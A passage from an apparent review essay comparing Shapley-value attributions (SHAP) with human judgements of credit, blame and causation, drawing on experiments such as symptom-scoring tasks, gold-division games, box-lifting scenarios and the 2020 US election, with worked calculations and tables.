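Heskes and colleagues did not test their prediction about human judgement, but other researchers have run roughly the kind of experiment needed to test it. In a credit-division task, people who know the rule behind an outcome divide credit for the outcome among the factors that produced it.

SHAP's developers ran three small studies like this and concluded that Shapley values match human intuition. But when researchers asked people to divide rewards in cooperative games, the answers were often very different from Shapley values.

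### Blaming symptoms for a sickness score

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of people who understand that model. To test this, they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small tasks. Thirty of them learned about a sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough.

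The Shapley calculation starts from a patient with neither symptom. If the fever comes first, it adds 5 and the cough then subtracts 3. In the other order, the cough adds 5 and the fever subtracts 3, so each symptom averages 1. Lundberg and Lee compared the participants' most common answer with SHAP values and with rival methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the input. They reported much stronger agreement with SHAP.

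Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a decision tree that checks for a fever and then for a cough. The tree gives a disease risk of 80 to a person with both symptoms and roughly 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. The researchers told participants that a person's risk rose from 20 to 80 when both symptoms were found, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the symptoms. Participants could enter any numbers.

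Learning of the first symptom raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning of the second raises it to 80. Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. An equal split was also the most common answer among participants. Fewer gave the fever more credit, and fewer still gave the cough more.

That last answer resembles the output of the Saabas method, an older heuristic for trees. The method follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output when the tree checks it. Because this tree checks for a fever first, the fever gets 20 and the cough gets 40.

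Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used more cases in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They asked 33 English-speaking people in the United States to explain the scores of four small models, each with three yes-or-no inputs: fever, cough and headache. Headache doesn't affect the score in any of them, while fever and cough add 2 points each. The SUM model has only these effects. The AND, OR and XOR models also add a bonus for certain combinations of fever and cough. Participants didn't see the models' names.

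For each of the four models, participants divided the blame for three patients, giving 12 cases in total: one patient had only a headache, one had a cough and a headache, and one had all three symptoms. The researchers turned the answers into one consensus allocation per case and scored each attribution method by summing the absolute differences between its numbers and the consensus. Every method based on Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all 12 cases, while the Saabas method differed substantially from it in several.

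The preprint describes OR as adding 6 points when either symptom is present "but not both", which is the usual definition of XOR, and it doesn't define XOR. The benchmark code in a copy of the SHAP software lists OR and XOR as separate tests. *Explaining a simple OR function*, an unrelated example in the SHAP documentation, counts an OR as true when either or both inputs are true. So the preprint's wording is probably a mistake, and OR was probably meant to add 6 points whether one or both symptoms are present. The table is based on the assumptions that OR works this way and that XOR adds 6 points when exactly one symptom is present. Credits are Shapley values measured against a patient with no symptoms.

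| Model | Cough and headache: score | Credit to cough | All three symptoms: score | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| OR | 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| XOR | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the preprint's wording for OR is right after all, the OR row becomes identical to the XOR row. Fever and cough still get equal credit, so the doubt about the definition has little effect on what the study can show.

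### What an equal split can't reveal

A patient with only a headache has a score of 0 in every model, so in four of the 12 cases there is no credit to divide. In another four, the cough is the only symptom present that affects the score, so it gets all the credit. In the remaining four, the patient has all three symptoms, and fever and cough are interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom gives them equal Shapley values.

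A participant could therefore match the Shapley values in all 12 cases by splitting the score equally among the symptoms that are present and used by the model. This doesn't require averaging over orders or working out what the score would have been without one of the symptoms. The same shortcut works for the 2017 sickness score and the 2018 tree.

The 2018 paper contains an example that would have separated the two rules. Lundberg and colleagues describe a second tree, in which a cough also raises the risk by 10 whether or not there is a fever. A patient with both symptoms now has a risk of 90, against an average of 25, which leaves 65 points to divide. The Shapley values are 30 for the fever and 35 for the cough, while an equal split would give 32.5 to each. The paper uses this tree to show that the Saabas method goes wrong, since it gives the fever 40 and the cough only 25 although the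 cough now matters more. But the participants judged only the first tree, where the symptoms are interchangeable. (With a gap this small, a realistic test would need a larger bonus for the cough, since many people would round.)

The studies provide some evidence against letting an arbitrary order decide the credit. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the Saabas calculation is the Shapley calculation restricted to the order in which the tree checks the features. Most people apparently didn't think this order should matter. Asymmetric Shapley values also restrict the orders, but to put causes before effects, and these tasks gave people no reason to think that a fever causes a cough or the reverse. Someone who ignores the order of checks in a tree might still give extra credit to a root cause.

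For the same reason, the tasks can't help choose between marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values, which coincide when the features are independent and don't affect one another. The 2019 comparison used a reference population with independent features, so the Shapley-based methods couldn't differ in how they handled correlated features. The same paper includes automatic explanation tests that account for correlations, but the human cases don't.

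Participants were dividing a score whose formula does not include infection. They may well have believed that an infection often causes both a fever and a cough, but that belief was irrelevant to the question.

Agreement also depended on the reference population. Lundberg and colleagues compared every patient with a healthy population. If they had instead used a population in which half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough, the average score under SUM would have been 2. A patient with neither symptom would score 0, and the Shapley values would assign −1 to the missing fever and −1 to the missing cough. These values correctly explain why the score is below average, but a participant would probably think a score of 0 needs no explanation.

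### Three men and a five-dollar prize

The other task in the 2017 study is more informative. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The first man answered 5 questions correctly, the second answered 4 and the third answered none. Together they earned $5, and participants divided credit for the money among the men.

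In the cooperative game, a group's value is the highest score in it. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second man and $1 if he arrives after. Each happens in half the orders, so his average is $3. The second man adds $4 if he arrives before the first man and nothing if he arrives after, so his average is $2. The third man never adds anything, so his average is $0.

Unlike the symptoms, the men are not interchangeable, and several reasonable rules give different answers.

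| Rule | First man | Second man | Third man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| All to the best scorer | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares for everyone | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Equal shares for those who scored | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| In proportion to scores | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0 |

A good argument for giving everything to the best scorer is that the group would have earned the same $5 without the second man. Shapley values still credit the second man for what he would have added if the first man had not been there. Lundberg and Lee again report that the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods.

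This is the best result for Shapley values among the three studies, but someone who divided the money in proportion to the scores and rounded to whole dollars would also answer 3, 2 and 0. People seem more likely to reach that answer by proportional division, which is a familiar idea, than by averaging over six orders of arrival. Different scores would distinguish the two rules. With scores of 10, 2 and 0 and a prize of $10, for example, the Shapley values are 9, 1 and 0, while proportional division gives about 8.33, 1.67 and 0.

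The task also can't test causal Shapley values, because one man's score has no influence on another's.

### Sharing gold in a video game

For evidence about games with unequal players we can turn to research on fair division. d’Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, describe an earlier experiment by Geoffroy De Clippel and Kareen Rozen. Three recipients earned baskets of items by answering trivia questions, and impartial decision makers then divided money among them, based on the value of the baskets. De Clippel and Rozen concluded that people choose a compromise between the Shapley value and an equal split:

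$$\text{share} = \alpha \times \text{Shapley value} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{equal share}$$

A person with $\alpha = 1$ follows Shapley exactly, and one with $\alpha = 0$ splits equally. For values in between, a player who contributes nothing still gets something. In a three-player game worth 60, a person with $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ would give that player 10. This compromise violates the null-player axiom but satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity.

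In that experiment, no basket was worth anything by itself. d'Eon and Larson wanted to test cases where players could earn something alone, so they invented scenarios in which Alice, Bob and Charlie play an online video game. Participants saw a table showing how much gold each player, each pair and the whole group could earn. The three players always chose to work together and earned 60 pieces of gold. Participants set each player's share with sliders, and could submit only when they had handed out all the gold.

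The researchers recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for each of two experiments. They dropped anyone who spent less than five seconds on a game and a few people who repeatedly gave nonsensical answers. This left 75 participants in one experiment, who each judged 11 games, and 74 in the other, who each judged 17.

The table shows five of the games. In the "1-Worse" games, one player has a lower Shapley value than the other two. In "1-Better", one player has a higher value, and in "1-Null", one player adds nothing to any group.

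| Game | A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B | A and C | B and C | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Worse-Solo | 40 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25, 25, 10 |
| 1-Worse-Pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25, 25, 10 |
| 1-Worse-Zeros10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 25, 25, 10 |
| 1-Better-Zeros10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30, 15, 15 |
| 1-Null-Sum60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40, 20, 0 |

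For 1-Worse-Solo, the calculation covers all six orders in which the players could arrive. In one of them, C arrives first and earns 10, A arrives second and adds 50, bringing the total to 60, and B arrives last and adds nothing.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 10 |
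| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 10 |

The game 1-Worse-Pair has the same Shapley values, but nobody earns anything alone, and C's value is lower only because pairs that include C earn less. If people followed the Shapley value, or any fixed compromise between it and an equal split, they would divide the credit the same way in both games.

Participants divided the gold significantly more equally in the Pair version of a game than in the Solo version, although both versions had the same Shapley values. This was true for all three sets of Shapley values in the first experiment. An equal division was the most common answer, and at least 25 of the 75 participants chose it in every game. In 1-Better-Solo, the players could earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, and their Shapley values were 30, 15 and 15. In that game, 14 participants gave shares close to what the players could earn alone. When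 d'Eon and Larson kept the Shapley values but made the players' earnings alone more similar, only 3 participants gave such shares.

The second experiment used games in which the players' solo earnings did not closely reflect their Shapley values. In 1-Worse-Zeros10, A earns 10 alone and B earns nothing, but B is a more useful partner for C, so A and B have equal Shapley values. Participants mostly favoured A. Their answers in the 1-Worse games lay roughly on a line between an equal split and giving A all 60. In the 1-Better games, their answers lay between an equal split and giving A and B 30 each and C nothing, although B's Shapley value was only half of A's. In four of the six 1-Better games, no participant chose the Shapley value.

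These lines would result if people mixed an equal split with a split in proportion to what each player could earn alone. In 1-Worse-Zeros10, only A can earn anything alone, so a purely proportional split gives A everything. In 1-Better-Zeros10, A and B earn the same alone and C earns nothing, so the proportional split is 30, 30 and 0.

De Clippel and Rozen's compromise fits much worse. d'Eon and Larson estimated the main direction in which answers to each game varied, and found it compatible with a line from an equal split to the Shapley value in only three of the games. In all three, one player added nothing and the other two had solo earnings that pointed towards their Shapley values. The researchers also tried a more flexible family of rules, in which a player who joins a group keeps part of the gain, which can depend on the group's size, and shares out the rest. Even allowing an error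 of 10 gold pieces, these rules described only 40% of participants, most of whom had split equally in every game.

### Which axioms people followed

The interface enforced efficiency, but participants could violate the other three axioms. They mostly followed symmetry. In the first experiment, they gave interchangeable players equal shares in 86.7% of the relevant divisions, and the remaining differences showed no significant tendency in either direction.

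Participants rarely followed the null-player axiom. In the four games with a player who added nothing, only 11% of the divisions gave that player nothing. Other participants often gave the player 5, 10 or 15 pieces, or the 20 of an equal split. d'Eon and Larson think people recognised how little these players contributed but were reluctant to leave them unrewarded.

To test additivity, the researchers compared games that differed only in whether every player working alone earned an extra 5 or 10 pieces. This change is equivalent to adding a separate game in which each player earns 5 or 10 alone and the full group earns 0. In that added game the players are interchangeable and have nothing to share, so each should get 0. By additivity, the division of the original 60 should stay the same.

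The axiom held in 258 of 444 comparisons, but 182 of those came from people who always divided the gold equally and so could hardly have failed the test. It held in only 76 of the other 262 comparisons (29%).

SHAP depends on additivity in practice. A forest model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and Lundberg and colleagues calculate its attributions by adding up the attributions for each tree. A person who doesn't divide credit additively might accept the explanation of every tree and still reject the total.

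The results also bear on consistency, which the SHAP papers use as a main argument for Shapley values. Consistency requires that a feature's credit does not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. Game theorists call a similar condition strong monotonicity, and Peyton Young showed in 1985 that it can replace the null-player and additivity axioms. As d'Eon and Larson point out, people who break both axioms can't be obeying strong monotonicity.

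In the two experiments, 89.0% and 95.6% of the divisions satisfied a weaker condition, that a player who adds at least as much as another to every group should not get a smaller share. So people often ranked the players sensibly even when the shares they gave were far from the Shapley values.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The apparent conflict comes mostly from the choice of cases. Dividing credit in proportion to what each factor would do alone seems to explain much of the gold data. In the 2017 sickness score, a fever alone and a cough alone each give 5, so this rule splits the score equally. The two symptoms also have equal effects alone in the 2018 tree and in all four models of the 2019 study, and the headache has none. The rule therefore matches the Shapley values exactly in every symptom task. In the maximum game, it gives the three men $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which match the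 Shapley values to the nearest dollar. The SHAP studies are thus equally consistent with people using Shapley values and with people using this rule, which fails when the players' solo earnings are misleading.

The results also depend on how researchers summarise the answers. Lundberg and Lee used the most common answer, and the 2019 study used one consensus answer per case. If d'Eon and Larson had kept only the most common answer, many of their results would have been "20 each", and readers would not have seen that some people gave more to players with high solo earnings. A consensus is a reasonable target if most people give roughly the same answer, but if they follow several different rules, it mainly shows which rule is most common.

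This doesn't explain why people assigned no blame to a headache that the score ignored but gave gold to players who added nothing. A likely reason is that Charlie, unlike a headache, is a person who joined a team and can have a claim to a share. The setting may have strengthened the effect. One participant told d'Eon and Larson that in online games, parties usually split their loot evenly whatever each member did. Equal splits are also quick, and Mechanical Turk workers have an incentive to finish quickly. The researchers suggest trying the same games with companies negotiating a merger, or with losses instead of rewards.

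### Credit, blame and bonuses

A defender of Shapley values could object that the gold experiments measure what people consider fair, whereas an attribution is supposed to measure how much each feature contributed. When people are asked "How should the gold be divided?", they may think about need, politeness or what will keep the team together. On this view, someone might know that Charlie contributed nothing and still give him 10 pieces of gold.

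*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) describes experiments about a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. A contestant's strength is the greatest force they could exert, and their effort is the percentage of that force they actually exert. The pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. In some versions, participants say how much credit each contestant deserves for a success, or how much blame for a failure. In others, they decide how large a bonus to give each contestant.

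People's answers depended on whether they were asked about credit and blame or about bonuses. The best account of credit and blame combined how much effort the contestants had made with how likely it was that a different effort by one of them would have changed the result. This account correlated with people's judgements at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. For bonuses, actual effort alone did better, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97.

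Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2025) ran the bonus experiments in *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, with 360 participants in the first pair and 358 in the second. They suggest that people judging responsibility work out what caused a past result, whereas people giving bonuses may want to encourage future effort. In the second pair of experiments, some contestants were told how much effort to exert. Participants still rewarded these contestants' effort, but its exact level affected the bonuses less than when contestants had chosen it themselves.

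So the objection is correct that people can separate a reward from responsibility for an outcome. This weakens the case against the null-player axiom in particular, because participants may have given gold to a useless player without believing that the player contributed. But asking participants to divide credit instead of a reward may still not measure contribution alone.

Suppose two contestants lift a box that weighs 5 together, each exerting a force of 3. One has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while the other has a strength of 4 and uses 75%. If a group's value depends only on the force its members exert, the two contestants are interchangeable and have equal Shapley values. Participants gave more credit to the weaker contestant who tried harder, and when a pair failed, they put more blame on the stronger one who held back. When two contestants made the same effort, participants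 gave them similar credit even though the stronger one had exerted more force.

If the game is defined by force, these judgements break the symmetry axiom, which fit the results of the gold experiments well. But participants also considered effort, which that game leaves out. A feature such as temperature can't make an effort, so judgements about bonuses or credit in teams of people may not apply to features.

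The box-lifting data also show a risk in judging attribution methods by how closely their numbers match people's. Xiang and colleagues gave the same scenarios to three older OpenAI language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For successes, GPT-4's credit ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90, but GPT-4 seemed to rate mainly force, while people rated effort and what might have happened otherwise. This difference was clearest in failures, where the correlation fell to 0.46. An attribution method could also match people on one set of cases while using a rule that they would reject on another.

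The weight people gave to solo earnings is harder to explain as kindness. In 1-Worse-Zeros10, the usual answers favoured A over B, although the Shapley value treats them equally. A wish to be generous to everyone would have pushed the answers the other way. People may have found the solo earnings the easiest numbers in the table to use, in which case they might also use them to judge contributions. Another possible explanation applies only to rewards: a player who could have earned 10 alone gave up more by joining the team than a player who could have earned nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people the same table and ask some of them to divide the gold and others to say how much each player contributed.

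## Psychological experiments on causal chains and unusual causes

Psychologists who study causal judgement usually describe an event and ask people who or what caused it, or how strongly they agree that a particular factor did. They seldom ask people to divide the outcome into shares, but their experiments are still relevant to Shapley values because they cover situations the symptom tasks left out, where one cause leads to another, causes occur at different times, or one cause was much more likely than the other.

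### Credit as events unfold

People sometimes pick the first event in a sequence as the cause and sometimes the last. To explain both tendencies, Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the events in order of time and $E$ is the outcome, the credit for event $e_k$ is

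$$P(E \mid e_1, \dots, e_k) - P(E \mid e_1, \dots, e_{k-1})$$

The Shapley calculation contains the same difference if $v(S)$ is the probability of $E$ given the events in $S$. This difference is what $e_k$ adds when the events are added in the order they happened, so an asymmetric Shapley value that allows only this order equals Spellman's credit.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, heavy rain floods the river 80% of the time, and a flood closes the bridge 90% of the time. The river never floods without heavy rain, and the bridge never closes without a flood. The probability of a closure starts at $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.072$. It rises to 0.72 when heavy rain falls and to 0.9 when the river floods. Spellman's rule therefore credits the rain with 0.648 and the flood with 0.18. The other Shapley variants divide the same total differently.

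| Rule | Rain | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.828 |
| Symmetric causal | 0.324 | 0.504 |
| Spellman, or asymmetric causal | 0.648 | 0.18 |

The early event doesn't always get more credit under Spellman's rule. If heavy rain had a 90% chance but flooded the river only 10% of the time, the rain would get 0.009 and the flood 0.81. So although Heskes and colleagues took a preference for root causes from her account, it supports that preference only when the root cause makes the rest of the chain likely.

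Spellman reported four experiments in which college students' judgements showed the predicted effect, even for sequences whose events did not cause one another. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) give an example of such a sequence in *The good, the bad, and the timely*. A pet fish will die if it gets more than one meal a day, and the mother feeds it in the morning, the children in the afternoon and the father in the evening, but no meal causes the next. In a row of falling dominoes, by contrast, each tile knocks over the next, and people tend to pick the first event as the cause in this kind of sequence.

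### Two people at one computer

Reuter and colleagues tested a sequence of the first kind with human agents. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and nobody knows that the central computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. One day both log in, and the email goes out. The researchers recruited 2,022 people on Mechanical Turk and asked 1,283 of them who caused the outcome in one of 18 versions of the story. Participants could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure.

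When the two women logged in at the same time, 81.5% of participants answered "both". When Alice logged in at 9:00 and Zoe at 9:30, only 42.5% did, and 40.0% named Zoe alone. With the names swapped, 36.4% answered "both" and 47.7% named the later person.

Reuter and colleagues count this result as support for Spellman's account, even though people did not favour the first event, and the calculation below supports their reading. Suppose each woman logs in with probability $p$. The probability of the email is $p^2$ at first, then rises to $p$ when Alice logs in and to 1 when Zoe does. Alice's credit is $p(1-p)$ and Zoe's is $1-p$, so the later person always gets more. With $p = \tfrac12$, the credits are 0.25 and 0.5, while the ordinary Shapley values are 0.375 each.

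The result fits poorly with asymmetric Shapley values in their usual form, which only allow orders that put causes before their effects. Neither log-in affects the other, so both orders are allowed and the two women get equal values. To favour Zoe, an analyst would have to order events by time even when they are not causally linked. However, about as many participants answered "both" as named the later person, and they had no way to say whether "both" meant equally.

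### When the result is already settled

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested Spellman's account. They invented a sport in which three athletes perform one after another, each scoring from 0 to 10, and the team qualifies for the Olympics if it scores at least 15 points in total. For each of 32 teams, 41 participants saw the scores one at a time and estimated the team's chances after each. They then used sliders to rate each athlete's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. The ratings did not have to sum to a fixed total.

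The informative cases are those where all three athletes had the same score, because ordinary Shapley values then give them equal credit. If each scored 8 or 9, the team had qualified before the third athlete began, so Spellman's rule gives that athlete no credit. In these cases, participants gave the third athlete 2.79 points less credit on average than the first two, compared with only 0.71 points less when each athlete scored 6 or 7 and the result was still open. Participants also gave the third athlete 1.97 points less blame for losing than the others when the team had already lost by the third athlete's turn, and slightly more when it hadn't.

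People gave less weight to a contribution that came too late to matter, but they still gave it some. Even after the result was certain, a third athlete who scored well received more credit and less blame than one who scored badly. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether the performance would have mattered if the teammates had done better or worse. Shapley values do something similar by averaging over orders, including those in which the third athlete arrives earlier. The researchers also mention that people might instead simply rate the scores and then adjust a little for lateness.

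A second experiment, with 78 participants, changed one instruction so that the athletes did not know each other's scores. Participants still saw the scores one by one, but the discount disappeared for teams with identical scores. It also disappeared when the instructions said that the athletes performed one after another. People had apparently been excusing or discounting an athlete who knew that the result was settled. If so, the order effect came from the athlete's knowledge, and a feature's position in a causal chain involves no such knowledge.

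Other work shows that changes in probability do not fully explain which event people choose as the cause. Gerstenberg and Lagnado cite studies in which people preferred voluntary human actions to physical events as causes, even when both changed the outcome's probability equally. Reuter and colleagues describe an experiment by McClure and others on chains in which an early event creates an opportunity for a later one, as when a forest fire allows the wind to spread smoke. People chose the later event when both events were physical, but judged both to be causes when both were human actions.

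Gerstenberg and Lagnado also describe a case from David Mandel's 2003 work. Someone poisons a victim, making death certain, and the victim then dies in a car crash. People name the crash as the cause, although it could no longer raise the probability of death. Either event alone makes death certain, so the two are interchangeable and Shapley values give them equal credit. Spellman's order gives all the credit to the poison. Neither rule gives the crash more credit than the poison, because $v$ measures only the probability of death, while people also know which process killed the victim.

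### A rare cause and a common one

Time plays no part in another conflict between people and Shapley values. Take two independent causes, one with a probability of 0.1 and the other with a probability of 0.9, and suppose that both occur. If the outcome requires both, its probability is

- 0.09 when neither cause is known to have occurred,
- 0.9 when only the rare cause is known,
- 0.1 when only the common cause is known,
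- 1 when both are known.

The rare cause adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, which gives a Shapley value of 0.855. The common cause adds 0.01 first and 0.1 second, which gives 0.055.

If either cause is enough, the outcome starts with a probability of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.91$. Whichever cause comes first raises it to 1, and the second adds nothing. Both causes therefore get 0.045. This equality is general. For a cause with probability $c$ and another with probability $a$, the Shapley value of the first is

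$$\tfrac12(1-c)(1+a) \ \text{ if both are necessary,} \qquad \tfrac12(1-c)(1-a) \ \text{ if either is enough.}$$

Swapping $a$ and $c$ changes the first expression but not the second. The causes are independent and neither affects the other, so marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all give these results. Experiments on such cases can't distinguish between the variants, but they can test what the variants have in common.

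*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 480 recruits from Mechanical Turk. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector needs two people or only one, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The first experiment used four stories about breaking rules or other obligations, and the second used four about statistically unlikely events. After the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension questions, 426 participants remained in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

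| What made the event abnormal | Condition for the outcome | Rating if abnormal | Rating if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a norm of conduct | Both causes necessary | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| It broke a norm of conduct | Either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| It was unlikely | Both causes necessary | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| It was unlikely | Either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Participants judged an abnormal event to be more of a cause than a normal one when the outcome required both events, and less of a cause when either event was enough. All four differences were statistically significant, but the decreases were smaller than the increases. In the first experiment, the increase varied between stories and was smallest in the only story with a good outcome.

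Shapley values match the rise but not the drop. The experiments changed how likely one cause was and left the other alone, and the credit $\tfrac12(1-c)(1-a)$ increases as $c$ falls. With $a = 0.5$, lowering $c$ from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the credit from 0.025 to 0.225, because a rarer cause makes the outcome less expected and leaves more to explain. If people reported shares of the credit instead of absolute amounts, their ratings should have stayed the same, because each cause's share is always one half.

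Icard and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Kominsky and others, on how the likelihood of one cause affects judgements about the other. In one version, Alex wins a board game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2, which the dice almost always do. In the second version, the dice must total more than 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. Participants saw the coin as less of a cause of Alex's win in the second version. The coin's Shapley value also falls, from 0.493 to 0.257.

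When either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win, an unlikely dice throw did not change how people judged the coin. But the unlikely throw raises the coin's Shapley value by a factor of 35, from 0.007 to 0.243. A defender of Shapley values can point instead to the coin's share of the total, which is one half in both versions.

| Change | People's rating of the cause | Its Shapley value | Its share of the credit |
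|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary, the cause becomes rarer | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Both necessary, the other becomes rarer | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Either enough, the cause becomes rarer | Falls | Rises | Stays at one half |
| Either enough, the other becomes rarer | No change | Rises | Stays at one half |

Icard and colleagues explain the whole pattern by supposing that people imagine alternatives, and imagine normal ones more often. Sometimes they imagine the cause absent and check whether the outcome would have failed to occur. At other times they imagine it present and check whether the outcome would have followed even if other circumstances had varied. The cause's strength is the proportion of successful checks:

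$$P(\text{absent}) \times \text{necessity} + P(\text{present}) \times \text{sufficiency}$$

If the outcome requires both causes, a cause with probability $c$ is always necessary and is sufficient with probability $a$. Its strength is therefore $1 - c + ca$, which rises as $c$ falls. If either cause is enough and both occur, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so the strength is $c$. A rare cause scores low in this case because people seldom imagine it happening.

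This is a detailed version of the idea that people judge causation by sampling scenarios, which Heskes and colleagues used to justify averaging over orders. Here it leads to a different rule. (Icard and colleagues caution that they tested the rule's predictions, not whether people really sample.)

Later studies have also found the reversal. *Causal judgment in the wild* lists six papers, including the one by Icard and colleagues, that found it with a wide range of materials. A study of 1,008 people in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* supported two further predictions that the sampling model makes about outcomes that require both agents to act.

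### Causal strength as an effect size

A model that Quillien published in 2020 produces the same reversal from another starting point. When scientists measure how strongly exercise affects heart rate, they can compute a correlation across many people. Quillien's counterfactual effect size model applies this idea to a single event by treating imagined alternatives as the data. The strength of a cause $C$ of an outcome $E$ is

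$$\text{average effect of changing } C \text{ on } E \;\times\; \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_E}$$

where $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the cause and the outcome across the alternatives. The result is close to a correlation, but it is zero for things that only accompany the outcome, such as thunder in the case of a lightning strike.

*Causal judgment in the wild* gives the example of Bob, who finds history easy and mathematics hard, and passes both exams. If he needed both to graduate, people say he graduated because he passed mathematics. If he needed only one, they say it was because he passed history.

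Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of passing mathematics and a 90% chance of passing history, so both exams have a standard deviation of 0.3. If he needs to pass both to graduate, passing mathematics makes a difference only when he passes history, which is 90% of the time. Graduation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.91} \approx 0.286$, so mathematics gets a strength of $0.9 \times 0.3/0.286 \approx 0.94$. By the same calculation, history gets 0.10. If one pass is enough, mathematics makes a difference only when he fails history, which is 10% of the time, so mathematics gets 0.10 and history gets 0.94.

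| Rule | Both necessary: rare, common | Either enough: rare, common |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.855, 0.055 | 0.045, 0.045 |
| Icard and colleagues | 0.99, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| Quillien | 0.94, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.94 |

Quillien's model doesn't fit all the data. In the board game where either success is enough, it gives the coin a strength of 0.12 when the dice are almost sure to succeed and 0.97 when they are almost sure to fail, although participants made no such distinction. Icard and colleagues' rule correctly gives the coin the same strength, 0.5, in both cases. However, *Causal judgment in the wild* cites a simple casino game with finely varied probabilities, where Quillien's model fits the data better than other prominent models do.

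*Causal judgment in the wild* mainly examines causal judgments about the 2020 US presidential election. On 29 November 2020, 207 Americans who had followed the election saw a map of the results. For each of the 26 states the researchers counted as won by Joe Biden, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that he won the presidency because he won that state.

For the imagined alternatives, the researchers used simulated elections from two published forecasts, 40,000 from FiveThirtyEight and 80,000 from *The Economist*. In each simulation, they drew a new result for one state, kept the other states the same, and checked whether the winner of the presidency changed. They averaged the effect and multiplied it by the ratio of standard deviations. A state scores high if it has many electoral votes and its result was uncertain, as in Georgia, which had 16 votes and a 58% chance of a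 Biden win. California has far more votes, but Biden loses it in hardly any simulation.

The scores from Quillien's model correlated with the average ratings at 0.77 for both forecasts. The researchers could compute the rule from Icard and colleagues for only 12 states with one forecast and 21 with the other. On those states, the rule's correlations were 0.62 and 0.57, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for Quillien's model. Participants rated Wisconsin above California, which has more than five times as many electoral votes. Biden and Trump voters ranked the states almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, although Trump voters gave lower ratings overall.

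Participants gave their ratings after weeks of news about close states. The researchers acknowledge that people may have inferred from a narrow margin that a state had been uncertain beforehand. That would affect how participants arrived at their probabilities, but it wouldn't explain why uncertainty made a state seem more of a cause.

The researchers compared several measures of causal strength but did not include Shapley values. The election would have been a useful test of them. State results move together largely because national conditions affect many states at once, and one state's result doesn't change another's. Conditional Shapley values, unlike causal ones, would credit a state for what its result reveals about the others.

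### Pivotal and critical players

Both of these models depend on how likely the alternatives are. Another approach counts how far the actual situation was from one in which the person would have made the difference. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, build on a rule by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. A person is pivotal if the outcome would have changed had that person alone acted differently. If $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make someone pivotal, that person's responsibility is

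$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

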